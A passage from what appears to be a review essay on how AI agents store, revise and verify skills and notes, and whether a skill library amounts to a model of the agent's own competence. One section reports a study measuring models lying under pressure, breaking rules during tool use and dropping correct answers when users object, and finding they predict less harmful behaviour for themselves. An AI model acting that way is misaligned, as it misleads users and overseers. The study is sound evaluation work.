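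The estimator needs its own trainable weights. When it relied on the original Flan-T5 representation, the agent never learned to grow anything beyond plants. When it shared its weights with the part that chooses actions, the agent learned to grow herbivores but not carnivores, and the estimator grouped carnivore goals with the impossible ones. Such an error can persist because an agent rarely practises goals on which it expects no progress.

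MAGELLAN does well on the four-part test for a competence model because its estimates are about the specific agent, cover failures, change as the agent learns and determine what it practises. But the evidence comes from a small model in an artificial zoo, and Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising from it to real-world settings. MAGELLAN also stores no procedures. The agent's skills are in its weights and the estimates are for goals, so an agent with a skill library would still have to connect its predictions to particular skills in the library.

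### Widening a skill's scope case by case

Skill documents usually contain less information about their limits, and *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) points out that they can mislead an agent if their assumptions don't fit the task. *SkillOps* (2026) proposes a stricter format, in which each skill has a precondition, an operation, a defined output, a check on that output and a list of known ways to fail. But somebody still has to identify the preconditions and failures.

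*SkillCommit* (He and Yang, 2026) starts with a very narrow scope and widens it only after tests. When an agent gets a task wrong, a teacher model that knows the correct answer writes a short piece of advice, called a patch. The agent then repeats the task with the patch but without the answer. SkillCommit keeps the patch only if the agent now succeeds, and otherwise rewrites it up to twice. This produced a working patch for 88% of failed tasks.

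At this point the patch has a scope of one task. SkillCommit next searches for existing skills with similar wording and checks whether they really are related by trying each on the other's tasks. For a skill $p$ and a patch $q$ from task $x$, the score is

$$C(p, q) = \frac{\rho(p, x) + \sum_{x_j \in W} \rho(q, x_j)}{1 + |W|},$$

where $W$ contains up to two tasks that $p$ already covers, and $\rho$ is 1 if the agent solves the task with only that piece of advice and 0 if it doesn't. On most of the benchmarks the score has to reach 2/3, so with two tasks in $W$, two of the three trials must succeed. A model also judges whether both pieces of advice rely on the same mechanism. If no existing skill qualifies, SkillCommit looks for other patches that could form a new skill.

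A model then writes the broader skill, with separate fields for when to use it, the procedure and when to avoid it. The agent repeats every task the skill came from. If it succeeds at all of them, the skill enters the library. If it succeeds at only some, SkillCommit can restrict the skill to those tasks, retest it and store the narrower version. Otherwise the library stays as it was.

In one of He and Yang's examples, an agent applying the NBA's rules for signing players approved two signings by the same team without noticing that the first used up a salary exception and ruled out others. The patch contained advice to update the team's salary and remaining exceptions after each signing. A broader skill made from this and similar patches applies to several operations by one team in the same year, and its "avoid" field excludes single operations and operations that don't affect each other.

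In another case, SkillCommit tried to extend a skill to seven tasks. Three versions solved five, six and four of them. SkillCommit then restricted the second version to the six tasks it had solved, and it solved all six again. The formula for ten trials would turn six successes in six into an estimate of 0.875. But the estimate would be too high, because SkillCommit had selected these tasks because the skill worked on them.

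With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the base model, SkillCommit raised the average score on six sets of rule-based, legal and logical problems from 68.2 to 87.8. The best competing method reached 73.7. On problems about airline rules, SkillCommit and ExpeL each corrected 24 of the agent's mistakes, but ExpeL also introduced eight new ones, while SkillCommit introduced none. On the 45 NBA test problems, SkillCommit raised accuracy from 28.9% to 71.1%. When He and Yang left out the final round of tests, accuracy was only 48.9%, which is ten fewer correct answers.

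They also had one model write skills for another. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, averaged 36.9 on the six sets without skills and 69.6 with skills written by the larger Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. On four of the sets, they also tried GPT-5.4, a model from another family, as the writer. Its skills raised the small model's average on those sets by 20.8 points, compared with 26.3 for the larger Qwen model's skills. According to the paper's appendix, the model that would later use the skills also performed the replays. The stronger models therefore worded the skills, but tests on the small model determined each skill's limits.

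He and Yang point out that the replays cover only tasks the agent has already seen, so they can't verify every case that a "when" field includes. The method also needs a reliable way to check answers, which many real tasks lack.

### Correcting the conditions in both directions

SkillCommit guards against claiming too much, but a skill's stated conditions can also be so strict that they exclude behaviour that works. In *Skill-V*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2026) try to correct both errors. Each skill in their library can have a rubric that lists when the skill applies and observable signs that the agent is using the skill as intended. After an episode, ordinary code checks the trajectory against the rubrics and compares the verdict with the task's outcome. A rubric may be too loose if the trajectory passes it but the task fails, and too strict if the trajectory fails it but the task succeeds.

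Both happened in ALFWorld. One skill was about counting the objects collected, and its rubric passed an episode in which the agent had brought one object when the task required two. The revised rubric counts distinct objects. Another skill was meant to stop the agent from repeating itself. Its rubric treated two identical actions in a row as a loop, so it rejected a successful episode that contained such a pair. Raising the limit to three was an improvement, but the rubric still rejected two thirds of the successful episodes used to test it.

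A language model proposes the revisions, and Skill-V tests them on stored episodes. The new rubric must not contradict the outcomes more often than the old one, reject a larger share of the successes, or have lower balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures). The revision must also leave the skill's basic purpose unchanged.

Ma and colleagues used Skill-V to train a model with 7 billion weights by reinforcement learning while its skill library evolved. The model succeeded on 95.3% of ALFWorld tasks and 85.9% of tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop. SkillRL, a similar method that mainly adds skills, reached 89.9% and 72.7%. Skill1 did slightly better on ALFWorld, at 97.5%, but its library had 5,000 entries, compared with 205 for Skill-V.

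The trained model succeeded on 78.6% of ALFWorld tasks without any skills, 89.0% with the library it had started from and 95.3% with the final one. Since the final library had 150 new entries as well as ten accepted revisions, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the revisions. A second comparison comes closer, with success at 68.8% when Skill-V could only add skills, 67.2% when it could also revise them after failures, and 95.3% when it could learn from successes too. Without the test on stored episodes, Skill-V accepted 46 revisions, nine of which made a rubric less accurate, and success fell to 75.0%. These effects are surprisingly large for so few revisions, and chance differences between training runs may explain part of them.

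Neither SkillCommit nor Skill-V gives the agent a success rate for each skill. Their conditions of use mostly describe the task, such as how many operations it involves, rather than how reliably this agent carries out the procedure. Skill-V can restrict the use of a bad strategy but can't delete it. It also tests every revision on past episodes, so after the environment's rules change, it can reject a correct revision because the old rubric still fits those episodes better.

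## Whether the stored record is accurate

Skill-V tests each revised condition on stored episodes because a language model's revisions are often wrong. Anything else an agent writes down may also be wrong. An agent can write a skill from the model's prior, before trying anything, or after seeing the results of its attempts. The two kinds of skill can look alike in a library, but in experiments they differ greatly in how much they help.

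### Skills written before any attempt

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares how agents do on the same tasks with and without skills. Its 87 tasks come from eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and natural science, and most would take a human specialist one to four hours. A fixed test program decides whether the agent passed. In one condition the agent receives only the task instructions. In another it also receives skills that people wrote or selected for that kind of work, after a check that they don't contain the answer. In a third condition, tried on three agents, the agent first writes its own skills with Anthropic's tool for creating them, then solves the task with only those skills.

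| Agent | No skills | Expert skills | Self-written skills, against no skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 61.2% | 8.1 points lower |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 66.5% | 11.3 points lower |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 60.8% | 11.5 points lower |

These figures are from the current version of the paper. The February 2026 version had different figures, so older articles about SkillsBench may not match the table.

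Expert skills helped all 18 agents tested, raising the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. This gain probably overstates how much skills help on an arbitrary task, because reviewers rejected tasks on which the conditions didn't measurably differ. That selection also favours tasks requiring knowledge that the models lack, which puts self-written skills at a disadvantage.

Li and colleagues read the trajectories and found three reasons why self-written skills did poorly. Some agents never found the skills they had written. Writing them took effort that would otherwise have gone into the task. And some skills contained confidently stated mistakes that the agent then followed. Only the third concerns accuracy. The other two would lower the score even if everything in the skills were true, so the loss of 8 to 11 points doesn't measure how much of their content was false.

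Expert skills helped more in natural science (a gain of 28.8 points) than in software engineering (11.6) or mathematics (9.7). Li and colleagues suggest that skills help most where the models' training data contained little about the procedures. An agent that writes skills only from what it learned in training has the least to offer in those fields.

None of this tests skills that an agent derives from experience, because the agents in the third condition wrote their skills before solving the task and without results from earlier attempts. ExpeL, ReasoningBank and ASI write theirs after attempting tasks, and all three outperformed agents without a memory. In a fair test on SkillsBench, agents would practise on related tasks and find out how they did before writing their skills.

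### Thirty rewrites without feedback

A skill can also start out accurate and get worse. Tools and conventions change, and people often ask a model to update, correct or shorten a skill document without testing the result. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of repeated rewriting without testing. They gave a model a skill written by an expert and a one-sentence description of its topic, and told it to identify problems and improve the skill. The model kept rewriting its own version for thirty rounds, without seeing any tasks or results. The same model then used the skills as an agent, so it could have adapted them to its own needs while rewriting them.

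All six models in the study did worse with the rewritten skills. On SkillsBench, the average pass rate fell by 7.1 points after one rewrite, 10.9 after five and 14.6 after thirty. On two other benchmarks, the model reads the skill and answers in a single step. Accuracy on logic problems fell from 86.2% to 71.4%, the same as without a skill. On medical calculations it fell from 89.7% to 78.7%, slightly below the 81.1% without a skill.

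Few skills in practice go through thirty revisions, but about half of the loss on SkillsBench came from the first revision. The developers in Huang and colleagues' GitHub study mostly made small additions, often soon after they started using a skill. Such edits may well do less harm than completely rewriting a skill when there is no actual problem to fix.

To find out what the rewrites removed, Guo and colleagues first measured each model's prior by having it write ten skills from the one-sentence topic alone. They then split the expert's skill into items, such as paragraphs, list entries and blocks of code, and another model judged how many of the ten skills included each item. An item in none of them counts as outside the prior, while an item in all ten is something the model would write anyway.

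An invented example is a skill for analysing readings from a laboratory sensor. All ten self-written skills would probably include the standard advice "Plot the data before fitting a curve". None would include "Subtract 0.3 from readings taken before the 2019 recalibration", because only someone who knows this sensor could have written it. After a few rewrites, that instruction might become "account for calibration differences", which sounds sensible but leaves out which readings to correct and by how much.

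Averaged over all models and benchmarks, 23.1% of the items outside the prior survived thirty rounds, compared with 84.2% of the items that the model always writes. Claude Haiku 5.5 preserved the most outside knowledge but still lost 63% of such items on SkillsBench. When a second model repeated the judgments on 20 tasks, the gap was about the same.

Guo and colleagues also compared the wording of whole documents. The rewritten skills became more similar to the self-written ones for about five rounds. The similarity then leveled off, but the pass rate kept falling. A document can look stable while it loses the one command a task depends on.

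### Putting the lost items back

The rewrites lost outside knowledge and the agents did worse, but the rewrites might have done harm in another way, such as by making the skills badly organised. To test this, Guo and colleagues took the skills from the thirtieth round, deleted sentences that contained distorted versions of lost items, and put the originals back. One version restored only the lost items outside the prior, another restored only the remaining lost items (those that at least one self-written skill had stated), and a third restored all of them. The table shows average pass rates in percent.

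| Version of the skill | SkillsBench | Logic problems | Medical calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's original | 40.2 | 86.2 | 89.7 |
| After thirty rewrites | 25.7 | 71.4 | 78.7 |
| Other lost items restored | 30.1 | 75.0 | 80.0 |
| Items outside the prior restored | 34.5 | 80.4 | 83.1 |
| All lost items restored | 35.8 | 80.6 | 84.4 |

On SkillsBench, restoring the items outside the prior recovered 8.8 of the 14.6 lost points, twice as much as restoring the other items. Restoring everything put back more text but recovered only 1.3 points more, so the length of the skill can't be the main explanation. This is good evidence that losing outside knowledge caused much of the decline, though not all of it, since even the fully restored skills scored 4.4 points below the originals.

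Guo and colleagues used this result to develop SkillDiff, which leaves the expert's text unchanged but marks every item that appears in none of the ten self-written skills. It also adds a note asking the agent to copy the marked items into its plan exactly as written. Pass rates on SkillsBench rose for all six models, by 1.1 to 12.6 points, with an average gain of 4.8. Evidently the agents had been overlooking some of the expert's unusual instructions even when they were given them.

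SkillDiff also finds gaps in a model's knowledge without asking the model to identify them. It compares the model's writing with an expert's, so it can't find gaps on topics that no expert has written about.

### Rewriting with feedback

Results from actual attempts help, though less than one might hope. In *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) had agents revise a skill over up to ten rounds. In each round, the agent attempted about 40 tasks with the current skill, and an automatic check labelled each attempt a success or a failure. The model behind the agent then proposed up to four small edits. The edited skill replaced the old one unless it scored lower on a separate set of validation tasks. At the end, the researchers selected the version with the best validation score, which could be the original skill.

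The experiment covered three models on five benchmarks. One combination was impossible because the model couldn't read page images, which left 14 settings. Each setting had three runs, 42 in total, that differed only in what the model was given before proposing edits: both successful and failed attempts, only the failed ones, or only the successful ones.

In 11 of the 14 settings, the selected skill was a revised one. Nine of these skills came from runs in which the model had seen both successes and failures, two from runs with only failures, and none from runs with only successes. On SpreadsheetBench, a set of spreadsheet tasks, GPT-5.5's test score rose from 50.2% to 85.8% with a skill revised from failures only, but was 47.7% with one revised from successes only. Perhaps a successful attempt gives the model little reason to change anything. But successes alone were sometimes enough. They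 raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on a mathematics benchmark from 41.5% to 61.3%, close to the 64.2% it reached with both.

Only 55 of 388 candidate skills set a new best validation score. The best version on SearchQA, a question-answering benchmark, appeared in the first round for two models and in the ninth for the third. Liu and colleagues therefore call the process "validation-filtered search" rather than steady improvement. The model tries many changes, most of which are useless or harmful, and the validation tasks identify the few that work. Guo and colleagues' models also made changes of mixed quality, but nothing rejected the bad ones. SkillCommit and Skill-V likewise depend on tests to reject bad changes.

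The filter is sometimes wrong too. Nine of the 11 selected skills improved the score on new test tasks. With one of the other two, GPT-5.5's validation score in mathematics rose from 51.4% to 57.1%, but its test score fell from 49.1% to 42.5%. The validation scores on this benchmark are all multiples of 1/35, so the validation gain may have been just two problems.

One comparison suggests that feedback can supply knowledge the agent didn't have. Liu and colleagues let GPT-5.5 attempt tasks several times with the original skill and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. On SearchQA, the resulting score was within half a point of the score with the revised skill. On SpreadsheetBench, it was 31 points lower, so the revised skill led to solutions the agent rarely found by retrying with the original.

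### Notes from Pokémon Red

In both of these studies, the researchers decided when a model should write. An agent working on its own also has to decide what is worth writing down. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes experiments on this with its Claude models. In one, each model played Pokémon Red, a long video game in which players earn badges as they progress, and had a folder for notes that it could read and edit.

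机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese account of the experiments, reports that the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files in 225 folders and won one badge after about 10,000 steps. It made a file for each battle, item and character it encountered. Much of this soon became outdated, and the agent spent more and more of its time on the notes. At one point it started a fourth main folder, and over the next 17 steps it created six files and deleted nine without making a move in the game.

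Claude Fable 5, released much later, had earned four badges and kept nine files in two folders, plus a summary file. It didn't record its money or its position, which the game displays anyway. Its notes contained routes, plans for important battles and rules about how the game works. Fable 5 is also far more capable in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that fewer notes lead to better play.

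Even a short, well-chosen note can be wrong. After seven failed throws at a Pokémon that is normally easy to catch, Fable 5 changed the timing of its button presses and caught it. It then wrote down a rule to change the timing after three or more failures. Catching a Pokémon depends partly on chance, so one success after seven failures is weak evidence that the timing mattered.

Another false note seriously set back Claude's progress. The player crosses Mt. Moon, a cave system, from west to east. Near the entrance is a ledge that the player can jump down but not climb back up, and it leads back to the earlier route. Claude used a nearby Pokémon Center as a landmark but recorded it as east of the mountain, when it was west. On leaving the building, Claude therefore concluded that it had already passed Mt. Moon, and recorded the cave as done. A few steps later it went over the ledge. The navigation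 tool didn't show the drop, so Claude decided that it had walked too far west, which fitted the false note. It went over the ledge three times, retreated to an earlier town, and never reached the next city in that run.

Claude's entry marking Mt. Moon as done is a small example of a false record of achievement. Claude made the entry in good faith and could explain everything it saw afterwards without correcting it.

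Anthropic then tried a review between sessions, which it calls dreaming. Its *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) defines this as a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and stored memories, looks for patterns and edits the memories. In the Pokémon experiment, Claude compared its notes with the log of what had happened, found the mistake about the building and rewrote the note. With the corrected notes, it went straight back to Mt. Moon and reached the next city. This is a single case, but it shows the benefit of checking a note against a record of events, which Guo and colleagues' models couldn't do because they had only the skill itself to work from. Such a review can't correct a mistake about something the log doesn't contain.

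Summarising can lose information even when agents have the sources at hand. In an experiment with legal contracts, several agents wrote their findings into one shared table and overwrote each other's entries. A briefing based on their notes covered 41 of 57 facts. Coverage improved when each contract had its own page, written by one agent, with the terms copied word for word.

Newer Claude models also seem better at marking which of their notes they have tested. In another experiment, the agent answered a series of questions about a database. It started each question in a new session, with only its notes from earlier ones, and learned the correct answer afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left scattered guesses about why it had been wrong. Opus 4.7 began to separate facts it had checked from those it hadn't. Most of Opus 5's notes contained a rule and how the agent knew it was right. The later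 Opus 5.5 averaged 0.838 with notes and 0.655 without, according to 박정환's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a Korean summary of the experiments.

When Anthropic told Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 to record only failures, both lost most of the benefit of having notes. An agent that writes down only its failures has no record of what finally worked. The result is consistent with Liu and colleagues' study, in which the model usually did best when it saw failures and successes together, although failures were the more useful feedback.

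### Notes that go out of date

The false note about the Pokémon Center was wrong from the start, but other notes are correct when the agent writes them and become wrong later. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) simulated tool-use tasks in which the method that works changes partway through without announcement. After a complete reversal, an agent that kept all its old notes did worse than an agent with no memory, succeeding 21.0% of the time compared with 30.9%.

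Replacing old notes with new ones didn't help either. A version that stored only the latest successful method for each kind of task also scored 21.0%. It updated an entry only after a new success, which was rare while it kept following the old entry. A library like Voyager's, which never records later failures, could have the same problem.

TEPA, their own method, counts how often new evidence supports or contradicts each note. It estimates the note's reliability, $q$, from these counts, using the formula that gave 0.75 for eight successes in ten trials. TEPA withdraws a note if $q$ falls below 0.3 after at least five results. Under this rule alone, a note with eight successes and two failures would be withdrawn only after 19 more failures in a row. TEPA therefore also withdraws a note when its success rate over recent results falls below 0.34, which can happen much sooner. Withdrawn notes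 go into an archive, where the agent's ordinary searches don't find them but a person can still inspect them. With TEPA, the agent succeeded 95.0% of the time after the reversal.

Zhou and colleagues also give a condition for when old notes do more harm than good. If the agent retrieves an outdated note with probability $\xi$ and then follows it with probability $\eta$, it does worse than it would with no memory when $\xi\eta > b$, where $b$ is the benefit from the notes that are still correct. For example, if the agent retrieves the outdated note 60% of the time and follows it half of those times, the correct notes have to raise its success rate by at least 30 percentage points to make up for it.

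These simulations show how the bookkeeping works, but a fixed program chose the actions, not a language model. A real agent may notice that a note doesn't fit, as the agent in the ASI study often did on Target's website. Evidence from language models is mixed. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), Qwen2.5 answered all 74 questions correctly when given the current fact and an unrelated one. When an outdated version of the fact replaced the unrelated one, it answered only 33 correctly, although the prompt specified which statement was newer. The accuracy of Qwen3, a later model, fell only from 100% to 87.8%.

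Correcting a note may also not be enough if the agent has already drawn conclusions from it. If Claude had corrected the location of the Pokémon Center but left the entry marking Mt. Moon as done, it might still have walked the wrong way. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) measured this effect with facts. Accuracy was 90.7% when a corrected fact appeared alongside an old conclusion based on the error, and 99.6% after the researchers removed that conclusion.

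Both of these studies concern facts. For procedures, *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) refers to the benchmark WK-Drift, in which methods learned before a change could hurt performance after it. Agents can also fail to act on correct notes. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents on the hardest tasks retrieved the right, up-to-date value in 55 episodes but acted on it in only 30.

### What models write about themselves

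A note about Mt. Moon can be checked against a log of the game. A note such as "I tend to give in when a user insists" is harder to check, and an agent might write it without having looked at its own record. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested how well language models predict their own behaviour. Their nine evaluations covered behaviours such as bias, lying under pressure, breaking rules while using tools, and abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. For each evaluation, they measured how often a model showed the behaviour under different conditions and asked the model to predict those rates. They tested nine models, three of them both with and without extra reasoning.

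The researchers scored predictions by their correlation with the measured rates, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation. When the models had only a description of the situation, the average correlation was only 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact questions from the evaluation. But asking the same models about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, and other models' predictions about themselves matched a model's behaviour better (0.35) than its own predictions did. The models' predictions seem to reflect how AI assistants behave in general, and little of how each model differs from the others.

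The only consistent difference between the models' predictions about themselves and about AI agents in general was that they predicted less harmful behaviour for themselves. Larger and newer models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave, but no better at identifying what was particular to their own behaviour.

The study provides less evidence about competence than about conduct, because only one of its nine evaluations measured capability, and the models largely agreed on which subjects were hard. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the variation in that evaluation was specific to one model, compared with up to 97% in the evaluations of rule-following during tool use. If almost nothing about a model's strengths is particular to it, a description of models in general will be nearly as accurate as a description of that model, so the test can't show whether the model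 knows its own abilities. An agent's competence may be more individual than a base model's, because it also depends on the surrounding software and the skill library.

A record of past behaviour helped the models somewhat in predicting their own behaviour. When they saw their own measured results under other conditions, their predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with what they actually did. A separate model that read the same results predicted the behaviour better, at 0.28. The useful information was in the record, and the models were no better than an outside model at using it.

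Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models became better at predicting the kinds of behaviour in the records, but improved little on other kinds. The training also changed how the models behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before training.

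## Whether an inventory of skills is a model of competence

In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, models predicted their own behaviour slightly better when they had a record of what they had done. A skill library is such a record, at least if the agent stores a skill only after succeeding with it. An agent with a large library might therefore already have a model of its own competence, even if nobody intended to build one.

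### The argument in three premises

The argument for this conclusion is short:

1. The agent stores a skill after succeeding with it, so each entry is evidence of an ability.
2. The agent consults its entries when it acts.
3. A record of one's own abilities that guides one's actions is a competence model.

If all three premises are true, the Minecraft agent with entries for a wooden and a stone pickaxe has a small model of its competence, which grows with every new skill.

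Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, come closest to defending this argument in print. They think agents will keep improving only if the agents manage more of their own learning, which requires "metacognitive knowledge", including knowledge of their own strengths, weaknesses and skills. One of their examples is Voyager, which they say maintains a growing skill library and updates its metacognitive knowledge "by tracking its capabilities".

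Liu and van der Schaar distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic metacognition. It is intrinsic if the agent makes the decisions that shape its learning, and extrinsic if a fixed mechanism designed by people makes them. People write every agent's instructions, including any instruction to reflect, so they go by whether the agent or the mechanism is in control during learning. STaR, a method that repeatedly trains a model on its own correct solutions, is mostly extrinsic because the model never assesses what it can do. They count Voyager's knowledge and planning as intrinsic, since GPT-4 chooses each task based on earlier successes and failures. Voyager's learning process is extrinsic because it repeats the same loop for every task.

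Even Voyager's planning is partly extrinsic. Wang and colleagues wrote a schedule that controls how much information GPT-4 receives when it chooses a task. The prompt includes nearby creatures only after five completed tasks, the full inventory after seven, and the character's health after fifteen. The number of completed tasks is a crude measure of competence, and a fixed rule, rather than the model, uses it.

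Intrinsic knowledge can also be wrong. Liu and van der Schaar concede that language models are unreliable judges of whether they can do a task and are sometimes confused about which tools they have. Their claim that Voyager tracks its capabilities is fair of the whole system, but the curriculum supports it best, because it keeps lists of completed and failed tasks, so one can accept the claim and still doubt that the skill library tracks capabilities.

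### What an entry shows, and what a gap shows

The first premise isn't true of every library. Self-written skills enter the library before any attempt. *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent called SAGE to write its own functions. SAGE saves any function that runs without an error, even if the task later fails.

Stricter libraries also admit lucky successes. Voyager gives GPT-4 four rounds to produce a working program. If each round has an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of the four works is $1 - 0.8^4 \approx 0.59$. The library would then contain entries for more than half of such tasks, even though GPT-4 fails at them in most rounds.

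A defender can answer that Voyager stores the program, not GPT-4's chance of finding it. A good program might work every time even if GPT-4 found it by luck, which is much of the reason for storing it. But a single run can't show that the program is that reliable. The entry is evidence of an ability, as the first premise states, but the third premise is about a record of abilities, and a list of things that worked at least once is much weaker than that.

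Gaps in the library are harder to interpret. If the Minecraft agent has no entry for an iron pickaxe, it may have tried and failed, or never tried, or it may be able to make one without any stored skill. It may also have had the skill and lost it. Skill1, an agent described by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Skill1*, has room for 5,000 skills. When the library is full, it removes the skill with the lowest value of

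$$U(s)\,\log n(s),$$

where $U(s)$ is a running score of how well episodes went when skill $s$ came up in a search, and $n(s)$ is how often the agent has selected it. Since $\log 1 = 0$, a skill that the agent has selected exactly once scores zero, however well it worked. This is a reasonable way to save space, but it means that a missing skill may simply have been one the agent rarely needed.

An agent could also store its failures, as Voyager's curriculum does, but the need for this second record shows that the skills alone were not enough to model its competence.

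### A forecast for twenty tasks

In an invented example, an agent attempts 20 tasks. Its library contains a matching skill for ten of them, and it succeeds at eight of those. It has no matching skill for the other ten, and it succeeds at six. Someone who used the inventory as a forecast would predict success on the first ten and failure on the rest, and would be wrong about eight of the 20 tasks.

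| Prediction | Right where there is a match | Right where there is none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read from the inventory | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 12 of 20 |
| Success every time | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 14 of 20 |

Ignoring the library gives a better forecast. The two predictions differ only on tasks without a match, so the inventory is more accurate only if the agent fails at more than half of those. If the agent had succeeded at three of these tasks instead of six, the inventory would have been right 15 times and the constant prediction 11 times. An inventory is therefore more useful for predicting the results of a weak agent than those of a strong one.

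The inventory does contain some information, since the agent succeeds more often when it has a matching skill. Someone who knew both success rates could predict an 80% chance of success with a match and 60% without. A common score for such predictions is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), averaged over all tasks. Lower is better. These predictions score 0.20, while predicting 70% for every task scores 0.21. The improvement is tiny, and it requires knowing two success rates that the library doesn't contain.

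The figures also don't show that the skills helped, because the ten tasks with a match may have been easier. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026), a review of how researchers evaluate skills, gives an example. In a study by Cho and Park, an agent succeeded more often on tasks where it retrieved a skill than on tasks where it didn't. But on the tasks where it retrieved one, it did worse than in runs of the same tasks with skills unavailable. Zhang adds that this second comparison can also mislead, because an agent that tends to look for a skill after an early mistake will retrieve skills more often in runs that are already going badly.

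### Choosing how and choosing whether

Most agents with a skill library consult it, as the second premise requires, but usually only after their task is set. Voyager chooses its task before it searches for programs, and a web agent receives its task from a user. The entries therefore affect how the agent does the task, not whether it takes the task on.

*Externalization in LLM Agents* compares a skill file to a written list, an example from Donald Norman's work on objects that help people think. With a shopping list, a person can read what to buy instead of remembering it. A skill file similarly spares the model from working out a procedure again, but the model still has to interpret the situation and recognise whether the skill applies. The file also doesn't show whether the model can carry out the procedure, just as a shopping list doesn't show whether the shopper has enough money.

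Some systems do decide whether to attempt a task before starting it. Zhang describes one called RADEG, which uses the task and the skills retrieved for it to estimate the probability that the agent will earn any reward, and launches the agent only if the estimate is high enough. One would expect a competence model to be used this way, but the estimate comes from a separate predictor, not from the skills themselves.

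One could skip the predictor and have the agent decline any task for which it finds no matching skill. The second premise would then be true in the relevant sense. But in the example above, this agent would give up six successes to avoid four failures, which is worthwhile only if a failure does more than one and a half times as much harm as a success does good. That might be the case for an agent that books flights with someone's credit card, but it probably isn't for one that searches for headphones.

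### Whose abilities the entries describe

The third premise is about a record of an agent's *own* abilities. Voyager's library also helped AutoGPT, which had no part in building it. A program that works for several agents seems to describe how to do something in Minecraft rather than what any one of them can do.

Suppose two agents swap skill libraries. One runs on a large model and has learned to use shopping sites, and the other runs on a small model and has practised with spreadsheets. Does either library now contain anything false?

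A bare skill library makes no claims about the agent that owns it, so nothing in it becomes false when another agent takes it over. A function that sorts products by price may stop working for the new owner, but it contains no statement that could become untrue. Only additions such as SkillWeaver's usage logs, which are about the previous owner, would be wrong after the transfer. Similarly, a cookbook stays as accurate as before when it passes to another cook, but a note in the first cook's notebook that "My soufflés collapse about half the time in the old oven" may become false, because "my" now refers to someone else.

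Defenders could reply that the entries are indirectly about their owner, because the agent wrote them for its own interface and in a form it could use. A tailored jacket contains information about the person it fits in much the same way. There is good evidence that fit matters. In *Skill is Not One-Size-Fits-All*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave one library of written skills to four Qwen3 models of different sizes and tested them on ALFWorld's household tasks.

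| Model | Without skills | With the shared library |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 17.1% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.1% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.9% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.4% | 41.4% |

Three models improved and one got worse. The effect on Qwen3-8B also varied greatly by type of task. Its success rate fell from 54.3% to 17.1% on tasks that involve moving a single object, but rose from 6.2% to 31.2% on heating tasks. Yu and colleagues concluded from the model's trajectories that without the skills it often solved tasks with a short, direct series of actions, and that the skills made it explore and deliberate too much.

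So a library can suit one model and not another, but nobody could have learned from this library which model it would harm, because the fit depends on facts about the model that the skills leave out. To adapt the library to each model, Yu and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite the skills using a "model card" that listed the target model's size, training, strengths and weaknesses. The stronger model also read failed trajectories, and its revisions had to succeed in further trials. With the adapted library, Qwen3-8B reached 57.9%. The jacket analogy therefore supports the defenders only up to a point, since a tailor can guess someone's measurements from a jacket but would rather have the measurements when making a new one.

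### Taking the library away

A skill library might fail to describe an agent's competence and still contain much of it. Three groups of researchers have tested this by removing the library, with quite different results.

The largest effect was in Skill1, in which Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a single 7-billion-parameter model to search its skill library, use a skill and write new ones. The model succeeded on 97.5% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 80.9% for a version without a library. Almost all of the loss was on tasks with several stages. The success rate fell from 99.2% to 70.7% on tasks that involve heating something, but only from 100% to 96.7% on tasks that involve moving a single object.

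The two agents were trained separately, however, from the same base model and with the same amount of training. The second never had a library, so it didn't lose one it had learned to rely on. The untrained model succeeded on only 14.8% of tasks, so training without a library still put most of the ability into the weights. GiGPO, another training method that doesn't use skills, reached 90.8%. The 16.6-point gap between Skill1 and its version without a library therefore doesn't measure a fixed amount of competence that can only exist as stored skills.

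SAGE provides a more direct test because it removes the skill library from an agent trained to use one. The test used AppWorld, which groups tasks into scenarios of three similar tasks. The agent completed 72.0% of individual tasks with its stored skills and 71.4% without them. The share of scenarios in which it completed all three tasks fell further, from 60.7% to 54.8%, and the average number of steps rose from 12.1 to 16.0. The library made the agent faster and more consistent across similar tasks, but hardly affected whether it could do any one of them.

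Removing the skill library also had little effect on a robot agent. In *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents*, Yuan, Zuo and colleagues (2026) connected language models to simulated robot arms through a set of tools and tested them on 42 tasks. To make sure the skill library wasn't giving away solutions, they switched off both the library and the agent's ability to write skills. With the model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the score fell from 31.39 to 30.31 out of 100, or 96.6% of the original score.

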